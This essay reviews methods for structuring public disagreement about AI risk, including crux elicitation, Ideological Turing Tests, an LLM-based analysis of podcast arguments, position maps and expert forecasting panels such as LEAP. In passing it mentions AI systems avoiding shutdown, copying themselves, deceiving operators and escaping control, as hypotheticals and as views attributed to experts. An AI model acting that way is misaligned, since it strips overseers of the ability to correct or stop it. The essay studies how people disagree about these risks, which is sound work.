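# Structured Public Disagreement about AI: Expert Panels, Summaries and Living Documents, and Whether They Improve Mutual Understanding

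## What structured disagreement is meant to fix, and how success can be measured

Structured disagreement covers a range of methods in which people with opposing views work on their dispute under fixed rules. A panel of experts may answer the same kind of question every few months, forecasters may argue in teams, or two opponents may write and sign a joint document. Negotiators and mediators have long used such techniques. Since the early 2020s, research institutes, magazines and governments have applied them to artificial intelligence, where well-informed people disagree widely about how fast the technology will advance, how it will affect jobs and whether it could cause human extinction.

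The usual complaint about debates about AI is that the two sides talk past one another by answering different questions, using words differently, or rebutting views the other side does not hold. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) starts from the difficulty this creates for onlookers, who cannot tell whether the experts differ over facts, predictions, mechanisms, terms or values. The research organisation RAND has a similar worry, and its *Framing the Challenge* describes an effort to get beyond disagreements about definitions and find common ground on transformative AI.

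### Twenty per cent against a tenth of one per cent

An invented exchange shows how this happens. Maya says there is a 20% chance that AI ends in catastrophe, and Tom says 0.1%. Maya concludes that Tom has not read the arguments, and Tom concludes that Maya has read too much science fiction.

Neither Maya nor Tom has said which outcome they have in mind or what they assume about regulation. Maya means any outcome in which, by 2200, AI kills a large part of humanity or people permanently lose control of their future, assuming governments pass no strong regulation. Tom means the death of every human before 2050, and he has already allowed for the laws he expects governments to pass.

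Now take Tom over to Maya's question one step at a time. With her wider definition of the bad outcome, his 0.1% becomes 0.5%. With her deadline it becomes 3%, since he expects most of the danger to come late. That 3% is itself an average over two futures. Tom gives a 75% chance to strong regulation, under which he puts the risk at 1%, and a 25% chance to no strong regulation, under which he puts it at 9%:

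0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 9% = 3%

Maya was asking only about the future without regulation, so Tom's answer to her question is 9%. Her estimate was 200 times his and is now a little over twice his. The gap has shrunk from 19.9 percentage points to 11. The remaining gap is a real disagreement, which they have not yet begun to discuss.

A gap of this size can remain even when everyone is forecasting the same clearly defined event. The Forecasting Research Institute organised a project between people worried about AI and sceptics, most of them superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 ended at 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Both groups used the same written definition, which covered extinction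 and any collapse to under a million people or under $1 trillion of yearly output that lasted at least a million years. The gap was much smaller when the same people considered a thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, with medians of 40% and 30%.

### Five things people can differ on

Koçak and colleagues sort the premises of an argument into five kinds, using a scheme they built to analyse hundreds of podcast interviews. Each kind calls for a different remedy.

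- Definitions fix what counts as what. Maya counts a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe and Tom counts only deaths. Translation deals with this: both can drop the disputed word and name the event they mean.
- Present facts concern what is or has been the case, such as whether any AI system has so far evaded a shutdown command in a test. Here the two can collect data, or look up the data that others have collected.
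- Forecasts concern what will be the case, for instance whether governments will pass strict AI laws by 2035. Evidence accumulates and people can update, provided they wrote down a number and a date beforehand.
- Causal beliefs concern what leads to what. Maya may think that training a system to pursue goals tends to make it seek power, and Tom may not. Research can narrow this, above all an experiment for which the two predict different results.
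- Values concern what is good or bad, such as how much risk to future generations a cure for cancer would justify. More information is unlikely to settle a dispute of this kind. The remedies are those of politics: putting the case in terms of the other side's moral concerns, bargaining, or a partial settlement that both can live with.

Most disputes mix several of these, and people often try the wrong remedy. A sceptic who sends a worried friend more benchmark results is treating a disagreement about causes or values as one about present facts. Disagreements about long-range forecasts are also hard to settle, because no one can wait until 2200 to check a prediction about that year. The two sides need a related question that can be answered sooner.

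### Three outcomes that come apart

The organiser of a structured disagreement might hope to achieve three things. The first is to locate cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main dispute. The second is mutual understanding, which is how accurately each side can state the other's position and reasons, whether or not it agrees. The third is convergence, a narrowing of the distance between the two sides' stated beliefs. People who call a debate "productive" may mean any of the three, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the others.

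Understanding and convergence can each occur without the other. In the forecasting project above, Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, yet the two sides' estimates remained more than a hundredfold apart. Maya and Tom, on the other hand, might both read that a respected panel puts the risk at 5% and move towards that figure without learning anything about each other's reasons. Outside events can also bring estimates closer together. Three of the worried participants in the forecasting project lowered theirs because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI, not because a sceptic had persuaded them.

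A third party can find the cruxes of a disagreement while the disputants go on misunderstanding each other. Koçak and colleagues compare the recorded arguments of people who never met, which may help a bystander but doesn't help the speakers understand each other. Better understanding can even make stated beliefs diverge. Two people who both put the risk at 5% may discover that one meant extinction and the other meant a bad recession.

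### Testing understanding by imitation

A paraphrase test checks whether someone can state an opponent's view in a way that the opponent, or a judge, accepts. The best-known version is the Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in a blog post at Econlib (2011). A person tries to pass for a believer in the opposite ideology, much as a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation in Alan Turing's original test.

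Caplan was answering Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals could explain what conservatives think but conservatives could not do the reverse. Caplan replied that this could be measured. He proposed joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among libertarians. Caplan added that the comparison should match intellectuals with intellectuals and people in the same field with each other. He also drew a bolder inference, though he said it was not a perfect criterion, that a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it.

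In an early attempt at an ideological Turing test, the libertarian law professor Ilya Somin wrote out liberal arguments for his blog's readers, and more of them thought he had failed than succeeded. *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) points out that this was not a true Turing test, because his readers knew from the start that he was a libertarian.

For *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people on opposite sides of British disputes over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how far they agreed with the reasons, without knowing which side had written them. An imitation passed if people who held the imitated view agreed with it at least as much as with reasons from their own side. Petrova (2026) reports in *Passing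 the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility* that about 54% of the imitations passed on vaccines, 64% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. People who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. Those who said they often discussed the topic with opponents did no better on the test than others.

American results are mixed. In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols had 902 people write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. Half were lying about their party, and writers earned a bonus if they convinced most of their readers. Another 746 people, also paid for accuracy, did no better than chance at telling real statements from fake ones, even when those statements claimed to come from their own party. By contrast, in *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike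 Yeomans asked partisans for the most common arguments for and against Obamacare, the US health-care law. According to Mastroianni's summary, they did not do a good job of posing as the other side.

The difference in topics may explain some of this, but "passing" also means something different in each study. Brand's team scored agreement with individual reasons after removing the sarcasm and insults that many writers had mixed into their imitations, so the pass rates reflect the content of the reasons but not the contempt a real opponent would have seen. Mastroianni's team scored guesses about sincerity, and their readers called too many statements real. A statistical model sorted about 70% of the same statements correctly, so the fake statements did differ from the real ones in ways that readers missed.

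Short written tests are also easy to pass with stock phrases. Tom could learn to write that a capable machine would resist being switched off because it cannot reach its goal once it is off, without knowing how Maya would answer his first objection. An hour of Caplan's questioning might show whether he knows. Brand and colleagues accept a similar limit, treating accurate mimicry as necessary but not sufficient for productive disagreement.

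Taking an Ideological Turing Test can also change a person's views. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025), had 203 participants argue either their own side or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing, with a reward for convincing a judge. Arguing the opposite side reduced hostility and shifted people's own stance. These effects are useful when the aim is to calm a dispute, but they complicate measurement, because an organiser who tests people before and after a discussion may be measuring the effect of the first test.

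### Guesses about the other side, and asking people how it went

A quicker check on understanding is to ask each side what the other believes and compare the guess with the real answer. If Maya guesses that the typical sceptic says 2% and the real figure is 0.1%, she is off by 1.9 percentage points. The same method works on a whole field. The research group CaML noticed that people had very different intuitions about where the wider community stood on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), so it put contested questions on the subject to both a panel and that community.

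Mastroianni and colleagues give two reasons for caution. First, some respondents answer expressively. A partisan who attributes a monstrous opinion to the other party may only be saying that they dislike it. Second, researchers choose the questions, and they have no way to draw a random sample from all the questions they might ask. A team that expects large misperceptions will tend to pick items that produce them, and a team that expects accuracy could write just as many papers finding it. A further problem with AI is that Maya could guess the sceptics' number exactly without knowing why they hold it.

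Organisers can also ask participants directly whether they respect the other side more or see the dispute more clearly. This is easy to do, but it is probably the weakest evidence of these measures. Brand and colleagues list the standard faults of self-report: people give the answer they think the researcher wants, describe themselves as more open-minded than they are, and answer inconsistently over time. People may also be wrong to think they see the dispute more clearly. In the forecasting project, most members of each camp said they were satisfied with the other camp, but some added that the other camp had misunderstood them.

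### Measuring cruxes and convergence

To measure a crux, an organiser asks each person how likely each answer to the crux question is, and what they would believe after hearing that answer. Suppose Maya is now at 20% and Tom at 9% on the same question, and the possible crux is whether, by 2030, independent testers will find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

| | Chance of a yes | Risk estimate after a yes | Risk estimate after a no |
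|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 60% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Tom | 10% | 22.5% | 7.5% |

In each row, the estimates after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely that person thinks each answer is, must average to the person's present estimate. For Maya, 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 20%. The question is a good crux for the pair because the gap of 11 points would shrink after either answer, to 2.5 after a yes and to 5 after a no. This is possible because they expect different answers. If both had given a yes the same probability, and Maya had remained the more worried of the two after either answer, a gap that narrowed after one answer would have widened after the other.

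The weakness of all these figures is that they are people's guesses about how their own views would change. People may not update as they said they would, and they may not be picturing the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that when people imagine a question resolving "yes", those who already think AI is dangerous picture something alarming, while sceptics picture an event that only technically meets the question's wording.

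Convergence is harder to measure than it looks, because the result depends on the scale. Suppose that after a long talk Maya lowers her estimate from 20% to 10% and Tom lowers his from 0.1% to 0.01%. The gap between them has roughly halved in percentage points, but the ratio has grown from 200 to 1,000. An organiser who picks the scale after seeing the data can therefore report whichever result they prefer. Group medians can also hide changes, because they can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions. Even real convergence is not evidence of accuracy, since two people can agree on a wrong number or agree out of politeness.

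### The formats

These projects have different aims. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) hope to turn polarised debates into concrete strategies. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written by opponents, sets out what they already agreed on. Adversarial collaboration, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe it in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, aims for decisive tests that opposing scientists design together. No such test exists for a claim about the year 2100, so on long-run AI risk the method has become a search for cruxes.

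| Format | Who takes part | What comes out | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | A fixed group of experts, questioned repeatedly | Answers from each round, often with a short written reason (a rationale) | Locating disagreement |
| Persuasion tournament | Experts and superforecasters | Forecasts before and after discussion, with rationales | Convergence |
| Adversarial collaboration | Small groups of opponents, often with a moderator | Cruxes, forecasts or the results of a joint test | Locating cruxes |
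| Joint document or dialogue | Named opponents | One text with points of agreement and dispute | Mutual understanding |
| Official assessment or living document | Appointed scientists, who may undertake to revise the text as evidence changes | A report on the state of the evidence | Locating disagreement, mainly over facts |
| Live debate | Speakers and an audience | A recording and audience votes before and after | Persuading the audience |
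| Argument map | Analysts or software working from texts and interviews | A diagram or list of which claims support or oppose which | Locating cruxes |
| Summary for readers | Experts as sources, the public as readers | A short account or graphic of how experts divide | Readers' understanding of both sides |
| Mediated discussion | Citizens or opponents, with a human or AI mediator | A group statement or a transcript | Mutual understanding, sometimes convergence |

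## What recorded arguments and position maps show about where people diverge

Many people who disagree about AI have already explained their views at length in interviews, posts and papers, so researchers can compare those records without bringing opponents together. Koçak and colleagues did this with podcast interviews, sorting the guests' premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and values. Other projects have mapped where public figures stand on a question, or how disputed questions depend on one another.

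### From interviews to chains of premises

The Lex Fridman Podcast consists of long conversations, typically two to three hours, with scientists, technology executives and other public figures. Koçak and colleagues covered all but two of its first 493 episodes, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out what Fridman said. The models then extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from these summaries, along with the premises behind each one. They labelled every premise by kind and marked whether the speaker had stated it or left it implicit.

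Two models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, did each step separately. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checked both answers against the source material and made the final decision.

About 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers usually stated their facts and forecasts, leaving out only 9% of premises about the present and 5% of forecasts. They more often left out why an outcome mattered (42.5% of value premises) or what they meant by a word (about 40% of definitions). Listeners have to fill those gaps, and an opponent may fill them wrongly. The models inferred the missing premises by treating each speaker's argument as coherent and working out what it needed.

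Two doctoral students checked the extraction by working through 30 of the summaries by hand and then reviewing what the models had produced from the same texts. In November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. In June 2026, after the researchers had revised the system, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, and neither found anything invented. This is good evidence that the models can extract an argument from a summary, though a fresh sample would have made the second check stronger. The students did not compare the summaries with the original interviews or check the later step in which the models compared speakers.

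### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, appeared in separate episodes. LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and that developers can manage them. He expected superintelligence to arrive gradually, which would let engineers add guardrails at each stage, as they made jet engines safer over decades. He said people could use good AI systems against any that went rogue, and that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history.

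Yampolskiy concluded that controlling a superintelligence for good is effectively impossible, and compared it to building a perpetual motion machine. He argued that control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. He also argued that a system that modifies itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, and that an existential failure allows no second chance. The models added one premise he had left unstated, that no one has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

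Comparing the two chains, the models identified seven points of conflict. They then asked of each whether it would disappear if the two men settled one of the others. Three remained as roots:

- Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? (a forecast)
- Can a world with many good AI systems recover from the failures of rogue ones? (a causal belief)
- Does the history of countermeasures tell us anything about risks that allow no second chance? (classed as a present fact)

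The other four conflicts, including the one between jet engines and perpetual motion, followed from the first root. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable, so Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two disagree about how the technology will behave and whether people could recover from its failures, not about values.

This is a helpful reduction of two long interviews, but parts of it can be challenged. The first root contrasts LeCun's premise that superintelligence will emerge gradually with Yampolskiy's premise that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, but these could both be true. LeCun also says the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy says no one can guarantee permanent safety. Some of their dispute may therefore be about how much safety is enough, which is partly a question of values.

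In the same comparison, LeCun and Yampolskiy talk past each other on one point. LeCun says that "doomers" expect a single event in which one machine suddenly takes over. Yampolskiy's extracted argument neither mentions such an event nor depends on one. Other pessimists on the podcast did warn of a sudden transition, so LeCun's rebuttal addresses their arguments but not Yampolskiy's.

### How often opposed conclusions really conflict

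The researchers repeated this comparison for existential risk, jobs and human relationships. The models had already labelled each conclusion as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. They then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and checked whether one person could hold both. If so, the pair did not count as a disagreement.

On existential risk, 82.0% of 9,182 pairs truly conflicted, compared with 36.9% of 2,358 pairs on jobs and 25.7% of 1,030 pairs on human relationships.

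In about three-quarters of the pairs of optimists and pessimists on AI companions, both could be right, though a listener would probably assume that one must be wrong. For example, one guest may argue that a chatbot relieves loneliness in people who have no company, and another that some people will come to prefer chatbots to human partners. If these two debated each other, they could spend an hour defending claims that neither disputes.

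Sorting people into camps can mislead even when their conclusions conflict. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was optimistic about jobs and the investor Ray Dalio was pessimistic, yet both expected automation to eliminate jobs. They differed over whether the gains would spread widely, whether the labour market would correct itself, and how much is owed to people harmed by a change that is good on average.

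These percentages partly reflect how wide each topic is. Existential risk concerns a fairly narrow set of outcomes, so opposite attitudes tend to conflict. The topic of human relationships includes care robots, dating apps and social media, so two guests can easily be talking about different things. The pairs are also artificial, since most of these guests were not answering each other and might have qualified their claims if they had been. The researchers set the first check to miss as few conflicts as possible, so it probably counts some that don't exist. In one pair it flagged, Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the companion app Replika, saw great potential in responsibly developed AI companions, while the engineer George Hotz warned about AI-generated video feeds built to hold people's attention. On closer comparison, the models found no premise on which their arguments conflicted.

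The high figure for existential risk suggests that clearing up misunderstandings will reduce disagreement less on that topic than on the other two. The forecasting project run by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues suggests the same, because its two camps remained far apart even when they used the same written definition of catastrophe.

### Causes and forecasts

The next table shows how the roots divide among the five kinds of premise. The figure in brackets is the share expected if the two sides disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

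| Kind of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Present facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitions | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

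On existential risk, about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement are causal beliefs or forecasts. Present facts make up 38.6% of the premises in these arguments but only 19.0% of the roots, so an optimist and a pessimist can agree on most of what today's AI systems do and still disagree about what will happen next. More news about current systems is unlikely to settle that disagreement, but LeCun and Yampolskiy could say in advance what they would expect to see if safety measures were falling behind.

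This result depends heavily on separating present facts from forecasts. In an earlier version of the study, Koçak and colleagues used four kinds of premise and had no separate category for forecasts. Combining present facts and forecasts gives 44.7% of the roots on existential risk and 49.3% of the premises, so most of the contrast disappears, though the excess of causal disagreements remains.

The pattern is different for human relationships, where values and definitions make up 40% of the roots of disagreement. Kuyda reported that 80% of conversations with Replika made users feel better straight away. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, on the other side, did not dispute such measurements but preferred real human interaction, so more data on users' moods would not address his objection. However, the sample is small, with 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and values and definitions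 could exceed their expected shares by chance.

One objection to the finding on existential risk is that people may hide their values or not think to mention them. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recover unstated value premises, and that months of direct discussion in the forecasting project also revealed few moral conflicts. This is a reasonable defence for disagreements about the danger itself, since hardly anyone on the podcast favours extinction, but it is less convincing for disagreements about what to do. People who agree on the size of a risk may still disagree about whether to accept it, and they have little reason to say so when they are arguing about its size.

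The five categories also leave out disputes about what counts as evidence. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued that claims about existential risk are unscientific because no one can test them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, described a specific way an AI system could deceive its operators and escape. The models classified the roots of their dispute as one factual and one causal disagreement. The researchers regard it as partly a dispute about which claims are admissible, and they accept that their scheme has no separate category for this.

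The percentages come from models judging other models' work. On existential risk, both of the first two models found about 74% of the conflicts, and they agreed on the exact premises involved in about 60%. That is fair agreement for a difficult task, but models can make the same errors. The interviews also span eight years. Dalio spoke in episode 54 and Altman in episode 367, and some forecasts may differ because one guest had seen several more years of AI progress than the other.

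### Mapping positions on a bill and on a field

In 2024 Nathan Young and a small team built FindingConsensus.AI, a website showing how public figures and organisations would answer specific questions about AI. It focused on SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. The governor vetoed the bill that September. The site split the question of support or opposition into several smaller ones, such as whether the bill would reduce large risks, hamstring the industry, or effectively ban openly released models.

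One question was how many companies the bill would cover in 2029. Some people were confident that the number would stay at ten or below, and others were confident that it would not. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, expected more than ten. One of his reasons was that nobody knew how officials would calculate the "training cost" that brought a model under the bill. The disagreement came partly from this unsettled definition, which the legislature could have clarified.

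Young often could not find a direct quotation that answered a question, so the team estimated people's answers from their public statements. For instance, the venture capital firm a16z had said that the bill would damage the AI ecosystem, so the team placed it among those who thought the bill would almost certainly hamstring the industry. Young was tempted to guess even where an organisation had said nothing relevant, but decided that this would go too far.

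Unlike Young's map of people, the *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps questions. It built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of some of the main cruxes about AI risk. Each box in the map is a disputed hypothesis, and an arrow between two boxes means that learning about the first should change your estimate of the second. For example, whether advanced AI will act like an agent affects whether it will try to modify itself. That affects how suddenly its abilities could grow, which affects the chance of catastrophe. Two people who disagree about catastrophe can follow the arrows back to the first box on which they differ.

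The team drew most of this structure from published arguments, then sought comments from other researchers. It also designed an exercise to draw out experts' views, in which they sort cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices aloud. The purpose was to understand the debates, not to settle them. Asking experts when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is of little use if they understand the phrase differently, so the team wanted to learn how they understood such concepts before asking for numbers. When it described the method, the team had tried it internally but not yet with outside experts. Aryeh Englander, one of the project's leaders, wrote in an online comment that they had not got far with the quantitative part or the formal questioning of experts. The map is therefore better evidence of how the published arguments fit together than of what any group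 of experts believes.

### Asking experts why they disagree

Surveys avoid some of the guesswork by asking people directly. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI researchers and professionals about nine statements drawn from common objections to AI safety. The answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always switch them off. The other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives such as self-preservation. The podcast interviewees were similarly divided, with optimists saying that designers decide AI's goals and pessimists saying that dangerous goals could emerge regardless.

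The two views were less opposed than their names suggest. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, and neither "worried" nor "sceptical" describes them accurately.

Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety.

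| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem (making AI pursue human values and interests) | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence (very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI do what a wiser, better-informed humanity would want) | 77% | 8% |

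The share who knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well was 21%, but the paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it.

People who knew these terms were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it, since 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI even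 though most did not know the technical name for the argument.

The survey included a small experiment relevant to this explanation. Respondents read either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk, then rated the statements again. None of the passages changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. The experiment does not rule out the explanation, because a few minutes' reading does little to reduce unfamiliarity and only 87 people reached that part of the survey. But it provides no evidence that a short summary will bring the two groups together.

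Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been keener to take part. The wording of the questions matters too. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports what over 4,000 researchers wrote when asked what worried them most about AI. Its answer to the title question is "our survey suggests not". This can be compatible with Field's 77%, because a researcher can agree that catastrophic risks deserve concern and still name misinformation as the biggest worry.

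### Putting words in people's mouths

Even a plain number can change as other people repeat it. LeCun posted in 2023 that the probability of doom from AI was below 1%. Field, citing that post, describes the estimate as "effectively zero". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which took its figures from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, gives LeCun's estimate as "a confident 0%". The difference matters for policy because a 0.5% chance of killing eight billion people, for example, amounts to 40 million expected deaths, whereas a zero chance would justify no precautions. Such lists also mix different meanings of "doom", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for estimating its probability.

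Attributing a whole outlook to people is riskier still. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* suggests that most machine-learning researchers are guided by an implicit sense that things will go well by default. This might be true, but it is an observer's interpretation, and most of those researchers never said it. Opponents of the existential-risk view can do the same by naming an assumption they think its supporters must be making.

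Some inference is unavoidable, because a map restricted to direct quotations would leave out most people on most questions and reward public figures for staying vague. But readers cannot tell a quotation from a guess when both appear as dots on the same chart. Young labelled the positions as estimates and invited people to correct them. The podcast study marks each premise as stated or unstated, so readers can discount the unstated ones, but the researchers do not report asking any guest whether the reconstruction was right. A simple paraphrase test would be to send LeCun and Yampolskiy their own chains and ask each to accept or correct them.

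None of these projects tested whether readers understood either side better after seeing the results. Young, who mildly supported SB 1047, found it easier to empathise with some of its opponents after building the map, though he still thought others were arguing in bad faith. But he had spent weeks reading their statements, while a visitor to the website sees only the finished chart. Finding out what visitors learn would take an experiment like those other researchers have run on readers of argument maps.

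## Standing expert panels: who is asked, how questions are put and how answers are summarised

Standing panels ask experts for their positions, so readers don't have to guess them from old interviews. When everyone answers the same question, readers can compare the answers, and when the organisers repeat it a year later, readers can see who has changed their mind. How much this helps depends on how the questions are worded and how much is lost when the organisers reduce hundreds of answers to a headline.

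### A statement and a scale

The best-known panel of this kind is made up of prominent economists. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business has run it first through its IGM Forum and now through the Clark Center. The organisers send the members a short statement, and each member picks an answer on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle. Members also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. The website shows each answer next to the economist's name, and gives the totals both unweighted and weighted by confidence.

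The simple and confidence-weighted totals can be quite different. Suppose the statement is that AI will substantially raise productivity growth over the next ten years. Three economists agree, each with a confidence of 3, and one disagrees with a confidence of 9. By a simple count 75% agree, but when the answers are weighted by confidence, each side has 9 points.

The word "substantially" causes a second problem. Two economists who both expect growth to rise by half a percentage point a year may give opposite answers, because only one of them thinks half a point is substantial. Two others may both agree with the statement even though one expects four times as much growth as the other. The comments sometimes reveal this, and because the answers are named, a reader can look up what the economist has written elsewhere. The format is quick enough for busy people to keep answering, and it shows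 roughly where a profession stands on a claim, but it's less useful for finding out how far apart two people are.

### Who joined LEAP

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answer with numbers instead. The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the panel in June 2025 and presented it to the public that November in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which describes its design and first three surveys, or "waves". Those waves included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute plans to send five or six questions a month for at least three years.

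The organisers wanted the experts policymakers were most likely to consult. They drew up lists of highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, people who had helped build leading AI models, and staff at policy institutes. The economists' list included members of the Chicago panel.

| Group | People on the full list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
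| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

The 339 also include people who came by other routes, such as a recommendation from an invited expert. After the organisers re-sorted everyone by current job, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Not everyone answers every time, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts.

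The people who joined differed from those invited. About 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. The organisers counted anyone working on AI safety as having such ties. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered.

Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the answers. For example, if lab employees should be 18% of the sample but are only 8%, each one's answer counts 2.25 times as much. The actual weighting balances several traits at once, including age, education and continent. It barely changed the main results, so the surplus of effective altruists doesn't seem to have distorted them much. But weighting can't correct the results if the lab employees who found time for a monthly survey think differently from the colleagues who didn't.

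Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. Accurate forecasters can also win prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

### Questions that events can settle

Each LEAP question comes with background data and written rules for deciding the answer. Some questions ask for the probability of an event, and others ask for a quantity, such as the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. For quantities, panellists usually give a middle estimate, a low one that the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high one that it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

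Such questions are hard to write well. The organisers discarded one on the use of AI in school lessons because too many people had misread it.

Clear rules make it possible to score the forecasts. In the second wave, Murphy and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, of which only one had been solved. The median expert gave a probability of 60%. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

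The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If an event occurs, someone who gave it an 81% chance scores 0.19² = 0.036, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.7² = 0.49. A single question is weak evidence of anyone's skill, since events with a 30% chance do happen, but over dozens of questions the differences in scores begin to reflect skill.

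The experts were too cautious about one test of programming skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth survey wave, from late 2025, in which panellists forecast the best AI score on a set of very hard coding problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030, although the set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five.

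The institute hopes to use such results to judge forecasts about the distant future, by checking what the most accurate short-term forecasters believe about 2040 or 2050. This is sensible, but it assumes that people who predict next year's test scores well can also predict how society will change over several decades. LEAP is one of the few projects that could eventually test that assumption.

### Splitting disagreement from uncertainty

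Forecasts may vary widely because the experts disagree with each other or because each of them is unsure, and a simple calculation separates the two.

Suppose Maya and Tom forecast the share of work hours in which people will use AI in 2030. Maya thinks it will be 20% or 30%, with equal chances, so her average is 25%. Tom thinks it will be 10% or 20%, also with equal chances, so his average is 15%.

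Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Maya's two outcomes each lie 5 points from her mean, so the variance that measures her own uncertainty is 5² = 25, and Tom's is the same. Their means, 25% and 15%, each lie 5 points from the joint mean of 20%, so the variance that measures their disagreement is also 25.

Now put all four outcomes together: 10%, 20%, 20% and 30%. Their distances from 20% are 10, 0, 0 and 10, so the total variance is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50. The two parts add up to the total:

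total variance (50) = average variance within each person (25) + variance between people's averages (25)

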